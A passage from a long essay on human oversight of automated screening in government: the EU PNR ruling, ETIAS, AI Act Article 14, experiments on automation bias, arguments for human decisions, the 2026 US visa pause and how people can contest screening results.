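Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the case led the Court of Justice to consider whether the directive itself was valid. In June 2022 the judges upheld the directive. They called its interference with privacy and data protection "undeniably serious", but found that member states could apply it lawfully if they read it narrowly.

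Human review was central to that conclusion. The judges accepted that the software produced many false positives, and held that the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime essentially depended on officials checking the results properly. They also set out what a proper check involves.

An official must review every match individually, without automated means. The unit may forward a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime. It must also hold back any match it has reason to think discriminatory. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria so that they all apply the same standard, and the unit must document its reviews. If the official and the software disagree, the authority that receives the case must prefer the official's result.

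This is an unusually strong human safeguard. The reviewer can overrule the software, not just object to its result. She also has to find that there is suspicion, rather than just a computer match. Detective Kilmer's warrant application in Kentucky would have failed this test if Osorio's account is accurate, since only the match connected him to the cheque.

The judgment does less to secure the other conditions. It sets no minimum time for a review, so a member state could write excellent review criteria and still give its staff only 30 seconds to apply them. It does not require the unit to obtain information beyond what it already has, and it does not protect an analyst whose decision to discard a match turns out badly.

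The judges also ruled out using self-learning systems for the pre-determined criteria, meaning software that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned partly that criteria the software keeps rewriting are not pre-determined. They also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program selected a passenger, the official who reviews the match has no basis for assessing it, and the check becomes redundant.

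That argument is right about some software but not all of it. An official can check a name match without understanding the program that produced it, because a passport may prove whether the passenger is the wanted man. No document can settle a prediction that someone *may* be a trafficker, so the official has to look at what led to the prediction and ask whether it has an innocent explanation. She can't do that if the program is opaque. Strictly, the Court's wording covers systems that go on changing by themselves, so a government could argue that it may train a model once and then freeze it, but the worry about opacity would apply just as much to the frozen model.

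### How the EU's travel authorisation would work

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, ETIAS, will apply the same idea to people who can visit Europe without a visa. They will need permission before they travel, and software will handle most applications alone. Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, sets out the steps:

1. The traveller completes an online form. Software compares the answers with EU and Interpol databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and with a set of risk indicators.
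2. If nothing matches, the software grants the authorisation, normally within seconds, and no official sees the application.
3. If something matches, which the EU calls a hit, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit check that the data really concern the applicant. The unit belongs to Frontex, the EU's border agency.
4. If the match holds up, or doubt remains, the file usually goes to the national unit of the country that the traveller wants to visit. If another member state supplied the data behind the hit, that state's unit takes over.
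5. The national unit processes the application by hand and grants or refuses it. It may ask for more documents and, in exceptional cases, interview the applicant.

Software can therefore approve a traveller but cannot refuse one. This makes sense because a border guard will still check an approved traveller on arrival and can refuse entry, which gives a second protection to the people a wrong approval might harm. A wrong refusal, however, stops the journey before anyone has met the traveller.

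How much the official in the national unit can decide depends on the type of hit. Csatlós explains that the unit must refuse if the Schengen Information System, the shared police and border database, contains an alert denying the person entry or lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalid. In those cases the official can find that the software has confused two people, but she cannot overrule an alert because it seems unfair. The decision rests mainly with whoever entered the alert, possibly years earlier and in another country.

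The official has discretion over the other hits. The hardest to judge come from the risk indicators, which, as Csatlós notes, rest on observations about groups of travellers and may have nothing to do with the applicant's own history. Suppose an indicator selects young men from a certain city because many earlier visitors like them overstayed. If the official only confirms that the applicant is young, male and from that city, she repeats the software's check. To assess him individually, she needs other evidence, such as proof of a job to return to.

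The ETIAS regulation of 2018 forbids a national unit to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk-indicator hit, and requires it to assess the applicant individually. It also gives the unit 96 hours to decide, unless the unit asks for more information. An official under pressure could appear to have made an individual assessment by writing a sentence or two that restates the indicator. Once the system is running, it will therefore be most useful to record how often units ask for documents after a hit, and how often they then approve the traveller.

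None of this has happened yet, because ETIAS is not in operation. The EU had planned to start it in late 2026, but removed that date from its website. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, a biometric register of border crossings, which must be stable before ETIAS can start. The register went fully live in April 2026, with software faults and long queues. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told member states in October that ETIAS would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* (2026), a Serbian news report. The Commission has not announced an exact date, and nobody can apply yet.

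### The AI Act and its two-person check

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that police, immigration and border authorities use. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its results. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

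These demands are sensible, but knowing about a bias does little to prevent it.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features at a distance. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker independently misses half of the false matches, only about a quarter get past both. But if the second checker sees the first one's approval and trusts it, half still get through. Lookalikes will tend to fool both checkers even when they work separately, so the true share is probably between a quarter and a half.

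The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature has to decide this, so a police force can't exempt itself. But these are the fields in which a false match can put someone in a cell, and a second look at Osorio's photograph would have taken very little effort. The exception is easiest to justify in an emergency, such as a search for an armed man in a railway station, where people might die while officers wait for a second official. A narrower exception could have covered emergencies and kept the two-person rule for ordinary arrests.

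These duties don't apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this sort, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the EU's own large border databases, including ETIAS, even longer. AI components that enter service there before August 2, 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. If ETIAS starts in the first half of 2027 and contains such components, its officials could work for more than three years without the tools that Article 14 requires.

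### What experiments have found about reviewers

All of these rules assume that a person who can overrule software will use that power well. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from an algorithm, some of it bad, and watching how they respond.

In an early and influential experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk estimate still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The estimates also pushed their predictions of risk up for black defendants and down for white ones.

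The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Still, the result complicates the usual picture of automation bias, in which people follow software too faithfully. These participants instead erred by departing from it in the wrong cases.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias more directly in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants decided whether a school should keep a teacher, using a prediction of the teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the experts. The result was the same in the second experiment, with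 904 people.

The second experiment did find what the authors call selective adherence. People followed a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the authors suspect the scandal made officials more careful.

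This is an encouraging result about officials, but participants who defer equally to an algorithm and to an expert may still be deferring too much to both. And if the scandal explains the result, the effect may fade as people forget it.

A larger test with working professionals came from the European Commission's research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions. Each chose between candidates with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The system was either one the researchers had programmed to be fair or one that discriminated. The team then held interviews and workshops with some participants.

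The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, because participants had biases of their own. In the interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The Commission's accounts of this trial differ in emphasis. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission's research service, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally, and concluded that oversight alone could not prevent discrimination. These accounts can both be true. If participants changed their minds on one case in ten, whatever the quality of the advice, they would be ignoring most of it and also failing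 to tell good advice from bad. A low rate of agreement with the software would then be no more reassuring than the random reviewer's high rate of overruling it.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch a machine's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The sample is small, but all the doctors were working in their own field, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and had been taught that the software makes mistakes.

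The experiments give conflicting results on how far people defer to machines, and there may be no general answer. In all of them, though, the human reviewers did not reliably distinguish the software's good results from its bad ones.

These findings can't be applied to PNR analysts without adjustment. Most participants judged a case from a short file, and many had little to check the software against. An analyst who can look up a date of birth has a much easier task than a banker who has to sense that a recommendation is sexist. On the other hand, a tired officer at the end of a shift could easily do worse than the participants, who knew that researchers were studying them, had no queue of passengers waiting, and faced no inquiry if they cleared the wrong person.

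### Whether oversight rules protect bad software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt software they ought to reject.

The second, more original charge is that promising human review can make a flawed program look acceptable. Critics object when a government wants to use a program that makes many mistakes or discriminates, and the government replies that an official will check each result. But nobody has improved the program or shown that the official can catch its errors. If something goes wrong, the official is also the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish has called this predicament a moral crumple zone.

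*Ligue des droits humains* fits this description well. The Court knew that about five in six matches failed review, and it upheld the system largely because the review existed. Without reviewers, the judges could hardly have found the software suitable for its purpose, so human oversight made the tool lawful.

But the same case contains the best reply to Green, because the reviewers kept most of the flagged passengers from being reported to the police. If the Board's estimate is right, that is more than four million people a year. Some of those matches were probably accurate but outside the directive, and analysts probably released some people they should have reported. Even so, the review made a real difference to a traveller who was flagged because of her name and cleared because an official noticed that her date of birth didn't match.

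Much of the disagreement depends on what a government would do if it could not promise oversight. If a court or parliament would otherwise forbid the software, Green is right that the promise keeps a bad tool in use, and the question is whether the review is good enough to justify that. If nobody would stop the software, removing the reviewers would only leave it running without review. ICE, for example, began using Mobile Fortify without any law like Article 14, and having an analyst check each match before an officer acted on it would be a clear improvement for people on the street.

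Some defenders of human oversight also want it for reasons that error rates don't measure. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination. Green's evidence that people are bad at correcting software doesn't refute these reasons, but it does mean that a government that justifies its reviewers as a way to catch errors should have to show that they catch them.

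Green proposes roughly this. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could examine both before the system started. Public examination is difficult when the criteria are secret, but the evidence would not be hard to collect. Airports already test X-ray screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real bags and recording how many they notice. A Passenger Information Unit could test its analysts in a similar way, by adding false matches (invented passengers who resemble wanted people) to the daily queue and counting how many the analysts confirm. It would also need to plant some true matches, because an analyst who discarded everything would get a perfect score on the false ones.

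## What is lost when no one reasons through a case

Planting false matches in a reviewer's queue would show how many errors she catches. Even if she caught very few, and the software made fewer mistakes without her, some legal scholars would still want a person to decide, because they think the state owes it to people to have someone reason through their cases. Critics reply that officials often reason badly, and that anyone with a lot at stake should prefer whichever process gets more cases right.

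### The argument for a human decision

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a state refuses or detains someone, it owes that person judgement on their own facts.
2. Judging someone on their own facts means weighing the reasons for and against, including reasons that no rule foresaw.
3. A score weighs no reasons. It only places the person in a group whose past members turned out badly at a certain rate.
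4. So a state that acts on a score alone wrongs the person, even if the score is accurate.

Suppose a screen flags a woman who paid cash for a one-way ticket the night before her flight. Her father has just died, and she doesn't know how long her mother will need her. An official who hears this can see that the death explains the odd booking. A program that has only the booking record will treat her like anyone else with the same record.

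American courts have long accepted that a person should get to tell their side, even when little is at stake. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, cites *Goss v. Lopez*, a case about pupils suspended from school for ten days. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a school must tell such pupils the charge and, if they deny it, explain the evidence and listen to them. Pasquale argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain oneself, a judgement by a human being, an explanation of that judgement, and an appeal.

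The requirement of a human judge is the controversial one. Pasquale knows of no final court that has ruled on it, but thinks the case law implies it, since the cases concern humans confronting other humans. This inference is weak, because the same cases also developed around paper files, and nobody thinks due process requires those.

A better argument rests on what Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call role-reversibility, the idea that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement under the same process. A judge who could go to prison has a reason to take prison seriously that a program lacks. They think role-reversibility matters even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

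Role-reversibility fits border decisions badly, though it fits juries well, because a consular officer will never need an immigrant visa for her own country and so cannot swap places with the applicant. She can still imagine living apart from her child, and Pasquale also wants judges to have that kind of understanding. But an officer may lack it, or may lose it after thousands of interviews.

In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw offers a reason that doesn't depend on shared experience. He argues that authority exercised without reasons treats a person as an object of power rather than as someone who can think. An official who stops the woman at the airport and only points to a red light treats her this way. If he told her why he was stopping her, she would have something to answer.

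### Whether judgement is more individual than a score

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that supposedly individual judgements rest on generalisations about groups, as scores do. The official who believes the bereaved traveller relies on what he knows about how grieving people behave and how often people invent funerals. If he asks for a death certificate, he relies on most death certificates being genuine. He has put her in a smaller group, people with a suspicious booking and a convincing certificate, and judged her by what that group is usually like.

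Schauer is right about this, so the claim about scores has to change. The difference is that a typical score uses a fixed list of inputs, while an official can consider a fact that nobody listed.

An accurate score can therefore be badly wrong about people it cannot distinguish. Suppose software gives each of 1,000 visa applicants a 30% chance of needing public assistance, and 300 of them later do. Relatives have promised to support 400 of the applicants, but the software does not record this, and only 20 of those 400, or 5%, ever need assistance.

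| Applicants | Number | Later need assistance | Actual rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a supportive relative | 400 | 20 | 5% | 30% |
| Without one | 600 | 280 | 47% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

An officer who asked about relatives could tell the two groups apart. The agency could add information about relatives to the software's inputs, but the next applicant's case may depend on something else that nobody thought to include.

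This objection applies to scores and profiles that use only a booking record, not to all software. A large language model can read a letter about a funeral and take it into account, even though no programmer wrote a rule about funerals. Anyone who still objects to letting such a model decide needs a different reason, such as Mashaw's, or a doubt about whether the reasons the model produces are real ones.

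### Explanation and justification

"Reasons" can mean an explanation, which identifies what caused an output, or a justification, which shows why the outcome is right. In the Kentucky case, "the software returned your photograph" explains why Detective Kilmer suspected Alain Osorio, but it doesn't justify arresting him.

Software can explain a decision accurately without justifying it. An agency might tell the bereaved traveller that her score would have stayed below the threshold if she had booked a week earlier. That could help her avoid trouble next time, but it isn't evidence that she is dangerous.

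The justification given for a decision can also differ from the explanation of how it was reached, and people have no great advantage over automated systems in this respect. A judge may dislike a defendant's manner, decide against him, and then write an opinion that gives excellent legal grounds for the ruling. The opinion justifies the ruling but doesn't explain how the judge reached it, and readers can't observe his thinking to check.

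Such an opinion is still useful. Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) argues that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the speaker, at least provisionally, to treating other cases the same way. If an officer refuses a man a visitor's visa because he has no job to return to, he can show that he does have one, or that the officer approved other people who had none. He can do this even if the officer's real reason was that he annoyed her.

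Fixed software treats identical records identically, more reliably than any officer. But that consistency doesn't give the applicant a principle to dispute. If the software refuses everyone with a certain combination of 40 inputs, he can verify that it applied the same rule to him as to everyone else and still not know whether the rule is sound.

An agency could try to address this by having a language model write a justification for each refusal. The text might not describe what produced the result, but the judge's opinion had the same defect. Even a fluent text secures almost none of what Schauer values if nobody at the agency has read it or will defend it. The agency could secure much of it by adopting the text as its own position, letting applicants challenge it and checking that the model followed the same principle in other cases.

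### A screen that is never wrong

The argument's conclusion was that acting on a machine's output without anyone reasoning through the case wrongs people, even when the output is accurate. The clearest way to test this is to imagine a machine that never makes mistakes.

Imagine an airport scanner that gives each passenger a red or green light. For twenty years investigators have looked into every red light, and each time they have found a real plan to destroy the aircraft. Nobody who got a green light has ever attacked an aircraft. No one understands how the scanner works, and staff send home anyone who gets a red light without explaining why.

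This does not seem to wrong an ordinary plotter. The outcome depended on his own plan, which is specific to him and which he already knows.

The argument is stronger in the case of a man whose suitcase contains a bomb that somebody else put there. The red light is correct, since there is a plan to destroy his flight, but he is innocent and in danger. If nobody tells him what the scanner detected, the correct result can still leave him unable to protect himself or clear his name.

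Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that if the public cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate results look arbitrary, and people may stop accepting its authority. As Abiri makes clear, this is a claim about what the public believes, so it doesn't establish that the scanner wrongs anyone. The public might also come to trust the scanner, much as patients take drugs that trials have shown to work even though nobody fully understands how.

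Where explaining each case is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles for the whole system, short letters in plain language for serious decisions, and a way to get a second look. The scanner could meet most of these conditions, and so could an agency that runs an ordinary risk score.

The scanner is also used for an easier kind of question, because whether someone plans to destroy an aircraft is a matter of fact. Whether a defendant should go free before trial depends partly on how much risk the public should bear for the sake of his liberty, which no investigation could settle. A machine that was "never wrong" about bail would have to get that value judgement right, and nobody could know that it had without hearing the reasons for its answer. The argument for giving reasons, however accurate the system, is therefore much stronger for bail or asylum than for matching a name to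 a passport.

Real screens are very different from this one. In the first airport screening example above, about 91 of every 100 people flagged were innocent. Innocent people who are flagged want reasons mainly so that they can point out the mistake, and someone who cares only about accuracy should want them to be able to do so.

### The case for letting machines decide

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them supports it. The first is that a human decision might be more accurate, and the second is that it might let people take part and hear reasons. The third is that machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and the fourth is that they might harm people other than those they concern.

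Accuracy can't justify requiring a human decision where the machine is more accurate. Participation is also a weak justification, because officials decide many cases on paper without meeting anyone, and an agency can let people submit evidence to a machine. The complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals also applies to officials, who, as Schauer points out, generalise.

Huq would replace that right with one to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs for about 20% of the people given a 20% risk, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is poor protection. The invented visa score above is perfectly calibrated, yet it overstates the risk sixfold for the 400 applicants with supportive relatives. Huq also intends his right to address discrimination and due process, so he would presumably require more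 than calibration, but a government could meet the statistical standard with a very crude tool.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr similarly argued that American agencies can use machine learning, even to decide cases, without abandoning established legal principles. The *Mathews* test supports their argument because it weighs the risk of error and the cost of procedure, and good software might reduce both. But they conceded, in a passage Pasquale quotes, that a person who wants to cross-examine an algorithm could probably find its errors only in a proceeding that fully explored the algorithm and its data. Few travellers could pay for such a proceeding.

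The best evidence for the critics concerns human judges. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, analysed American asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by immigration judges. It compared judges in the same court who heard claims from the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Which judge a clerk assigned to the case could matter more than anything the applicant said.

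If 100 Colombians had gone before both judges, and each judge had kept to his or her usual rate, the judges would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. Whenever two judges disagree about whether someone qualifies, one of them is wrong, so they would have made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. That is an error rate of at least 41%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

The calculation assumes that both judges received similar cases, but part of the gap could come from differences in the applicants' stories or lawyers. In *Asylum* (2016), GAO adjusted for the differences it could measure in decisions from 2007 to 2014, then estimated a typical applicant's chances of being granted asylum before different judges. The chances still varied by 47 percentage points for people who had applied to the government on their own initiative, and by 57 points for people who had claimed asylum as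 a defence against deportation. The adjustment can't capture everything in a file, but unmeasured differences would have to be very large to explain gaps of that size.

### What each side can answer

A defender of human decisions can say that these judges failed to exercise the kind of judgement the argument relies on. If the result depends on which judge hears the case, the applicant was not judged on her own facts. The remedy might be panels of judges, stronger appeals or better training. Written reasons would help a court identify judges whose decisions are out of step with those of their colleagues.

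This is a fair answer, but a right to a human decision entitles the applicant to whichever judge hears her case, and that judge may grant 5% of claims. Critics can reasonably object to comparing the machines governments actually buy with the idealized officials in philosophers' arguments.

A program's consistency is an advantage only if its answers are mostly right. Pasquale describes MiDAS, a Michigan system that charged more than 40,000 people over unemployment benefits and billed them about five times what they had received. Ninety-three percent of the charges turned out to be wrong. An applicant who loses before a harsh judge might have won before another, but a program that gets a record wrong will give the same wrong answer every time that record is submitted.

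Asylum cases pose a further problem for software because nobody knows the right answers. A program trained on past Miami decisions would learn from one judge who nearly always refused Colombians asylum and another who nearly always granted it. Its decisions might fall somewhere between the two, which would make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Later events seldom show whether a decision was right, because governments rarely find out what happened to the people they sent home. Huq's standard works best for predictions that somebody can check, such as whether a defendant turns up for trial.

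Suppose someone checks and finds that officials who give reasons decide 10% of cases wrongly, while software that gives none decides 4% wrongly. Keeping the officials would then mean 600 more mistakes among 10,000 people. Some people would accept that for bag searches in return for a civil explanation, but most asylum applicants would surely choose the software, because a wrongly refused applicant may die.

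Pasquale thinks the state should not offer such trades. He imagines a disability scheme that pays people an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and stop their benefits without appeal. He thinks courts should reject the bargain even if it left claimants "better off" by some utilitarian measure. His argument is persuasive when a government pays poor people to give up a safeguard, but much less so when they get a better chance of a correct decision in return, because correct decisions are a large part of the safeguard's purpose.

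A state might be able to use both software and human reasoning. It could let the software decide first and give anyone it refuses an appeal to an official who must state reasons. The experiments on human oversight suggest that the official might overturn correct results as readily as wrong ones. But she would hear from the applicant, who often knows something the software doesn't, and most participants in those experiments had no such help.

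### A blanket rule without an algorithm

In 2026 the United States refused visas to a very large group of people without reasoning through their cases, and without using an algorithm. On January 14 the State Department announced that it would stop issuing immigrant visas, which allow people to settle permanently, to citizens of 75 countries. It cited the risk that they would become a "public charge", meaning someone who depends on government support.

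The department listed countries from which more than 30% of immigrant households received some kind of public assistance, according to a Punjabi-language report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) that draws on CNN. This is in effect a risk score with one input and a threshold, simple enough to work out on paper. Nearly 70% of immigrant households from a country just over the threshold received no assistance. The rule also depended on a person's passport, as the National Law Review points out, so it covered a citizen of a listed country who had settled permanently somewhere else.

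Officers continued to assess individuals during the State Department's 75-country immigrant visa suspension. Mehta and Chowdhary (2026), in *Federal Court Vacates State Department's 75-Country Immigrant Visa Suspension*, explain that a department cable told officers to keep interviewing applicants and deciding whether each was likely to become a public charge, and also told them how to act on that decision.

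| Officer's finding | Applicant from a listed country | Applicant from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A legal ground for refusal | Refusal on that ground | Refusal on that ground |
| No legal ground for refusal | Refusal under the pause | Visa |

For applicants from the listed countries, the officer's judgement affected only which reason appeared on the refusal. Officers signed the decisions, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sent the cable, was the main decision-maker. Pasquale cites an old American principle that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it, and the cable breached that principle as thoroughly as any automated system could.

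The rule left out facts that mattered in the case of a Brazilian entrepreneur. According to Mondaq, he had invested $500,000 in an Arizona hotel project in 2018 to qualify for a visa, and had since developed incurable cancer. The law tells officers to consider an applicant's assets and health, among other things. His assets counted in his favour and his health possibly against him, so an officer would have had to weigh one against the other. An officer could not do that using the percentage of Brazilian households on assistance. In *De Moura Gomes v. Rubio*, a court in Washington ordered the government on July 31 to decide his case again, without telling it what to decide.

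On August 21 Judge Jeannette Vargas, in New York, struck down the whole policy in *Catholic Legal Immigration Network v. Rubio*. WXXI News' *Trump administration's 75-country visa ban was illegal, judge rules* (2026) quotes her as saying that in many ways it was "not a challenging case". A 1965 law forbids discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas, and officers may refuse one only on a ground found in law. She also reasoned that Congress gave the officers "exclusive authority and discretion" over eligibility, as PBS's *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* reports.

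The courts disagreed about whether the policy had removed individual assessment. Vargas rejected the claim that it breached the public-charge law, because officers were still making individual assessments. Four days later, a different judge found in *Storie v. Trump* (2026), as published by Law.co, that it probably did breach that law. The government had argued that each refusal was individual because an officer entered it in a particular case. The *Storie* judge wrote that this argument "boggles the mind" and called the pause "the opposite of individualized". Both judges agreed that no assessment could lead to a visa.

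The refusals also show the difference between explanation and justification. An applicant from Colombia could get a complete explanation, that she was Colombian and the Secretary had ordered officers to refuse Colombians. But the justification did not apply to her, because the stated worry was that applicants would need public assistance, and an officer had just found that she was unlikely to need it.

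So the loss can occur without automation. A government can ignore people's circumstances by instructing its staff to do so, as long as they obey. Software that used the age, health, assets and skills listed in the law could even have come closer to individual treatment than this rule did.

Blanket rules can still be justified, and Schauer defends many of them, such as a fixed retirement age for airline pilots, which removes some fit pilots but spares everyone a contentious test. People usually justify such rules by saying that judging individuals costs too much or invites bias. Cost could not justify the visa pause, because officers had already interviewed the applicants. The pause also applied only to people the officers had cleared, who were the least likely to fit the statistic behind the list.

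The rulings also do not establish that everyone has a right to individual judgement, because they interpret statutes that Congress could change. Mehta and Zhanatova (2026) note in *Court Strikes Down 75-Country Immigrant-Visa Ban as Unlawful Nationality Discrimination* that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a presidential ban on entry by people from certain countries in *Trump v. Hawaii*, because the 1965 law covers issuing visas and not entry. A separate security ban on 39 countries remained in force after Vargas's ruling.

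When officers could use their own judgement again, they still refused many applicants. EconoTimes' *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (2026) reports that between August 21 and September 30 officials reconsidered about 706 of the affected applications, approving about 318 and refusing about 388. If those applications are typical, which they may not be, individual judgement changed the result for 45% of people. Some had also been refused on other grounds, and the department had meanwhile paused processing to train its officers to identify applicants likely to become public charges. KJZZ's *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* (2026) reports that immigration lawyers accuse the department of deliberately slowing the work. A government can influence officials' judgement through training and workload without formally taking it away.

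Automation would have made one important difference to the evidence. Because officers met the applicants, some officers told them that they were eligible and that only the pause stood in the way. Just before the pause began, one officer promised to try to print a woman's visa that day. When the government argued in *Storie* that the plaintiffs might have failed anyway, the judge could answer that the pause applied only to people in whom an officer had found no fault. If software had rejected the same people as soon as they submitted their forms, no officer would have made that finding, and the government's argument would have been much harder to answer.

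## Whether a person can contest the result

The visa applicants who sued in 2026 at least knew which rule had stopped them. People stopped by a security screen rarely know this, so even if they are free to complain, they usually can't say what the government got wrong.

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision about them as wrong, on known grounds, before someone who can change it. A complaint form alone doesn't give them that ability.

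### Challenging a result and getting a better one next time

Lawyers use "recourse" to mean any way a person can have a decision reconsidered and corrected. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, to mean advice on what to change to get a different result next time. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes. Someone who wants recourse accepts that the decision was right and tries to change the facts behind it, while someone who contests a decision thinks the facts already entitled her to a better one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and contestability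 a past one. They also note that the person and the organisation she is challenging are adversaries, so the organisation may have reasons to hide its mistake.

Counterfactual explanations, the most common kind of software explanation, describe a change to a person's data that would have changed the result. They suit recourse much better than contesting a result. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. Suppose her debts are really 30% of her income, the bank's limit is 40%, and her file shows 50%. If the bank tells her that she needed a ratio below 40%, she can calculate her own ratio and find the mistake. But the bank might tell her, just as truthfully, that she would have got the loan with a deposit £20,000 larger. That would help an applicant whose file is correct, but Aisha would spend years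 saving money she doesn't need, and the mistake would stay in her file. Huang and Grote suggest the simpler remedy of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct.

Most decisions have many true explanations of this kind, and an organisation that wants to avoid a dispute can choose one that gives no grounds for a challenge. A person contesting a decision often needs an explanation that concerns something she can't change, such as her race. Advice on recourse leaves out such characteristics because she can't act on them. She may also need to test several characteristics together. A program might reject a black woman but accept her if she were a white man, even if changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

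Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would, by the organisation's own standards, justify reversing a decision. Such evidence may show that the data was false, as when a court record belongs to a stranger with the same name. It may also reveal a relevant fact that the software did not take into account, such as the funeral that explained a last-minute ticket in the earlier example.

Their most original suggestion is to look at disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, including the random numbers it starts from. Suppose an agency trains 100 versions that are equally accurate overall, and 70 of them flag a particular traveller while 30 clear him. Either 30 or 70 versions are wrong about him, depending on whether his data justify a flag, so a version picked at random had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, if a share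 *r* of the versions flag him, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*. This assumes that his data are correct and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the version in use.

A 30% chance of error is a good reason to review the traveller's case, even though it doesn't prove that he should have gone free. Huang and Grote would count it as grounds for review, because they define contestability by the evidence needed to start a review rather than the stronger evidence needed to overturn the result.

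Both papers also propose letting people test a model with altered facts to see how the result changes. That might work for mortgages, but it would be dangerous at an airport, where a plotter could try different bookings until one passed. Letting travellers see and add to the booking details an agency holds would reveal much less.

### What a challenge needs

A person who wants to challenge a screening result needs:

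1. notice that there is a decision against her;
2. grounds specific enough to answer;
3. a chance to answer them, with evidence of her own;
4. an impartial decision-maker with the power to change the result;
5. a deadline for the answer.

The deadline can matter as much as the rest. A traveller who wins after six years has still missed six years of flights.

The American No Fly List is a good test of these requirements because people have argued over most of them in court for more than a decade. Officials choose the names, for reasons they could write down in plain English, and software only matches travellers to them, so the list's secrecy does not come from complicated software.

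### How a name gets on the list

An American agency or embassy nominates a person it suspects of terrorism for the main watchlist. Nominations involving international terrorism go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which holds the classified evidence. The Terrorist Screening Center then decides whether to add the name. The FBI runs the screening centre, which it renamed the Threat Screening Center in 2025.

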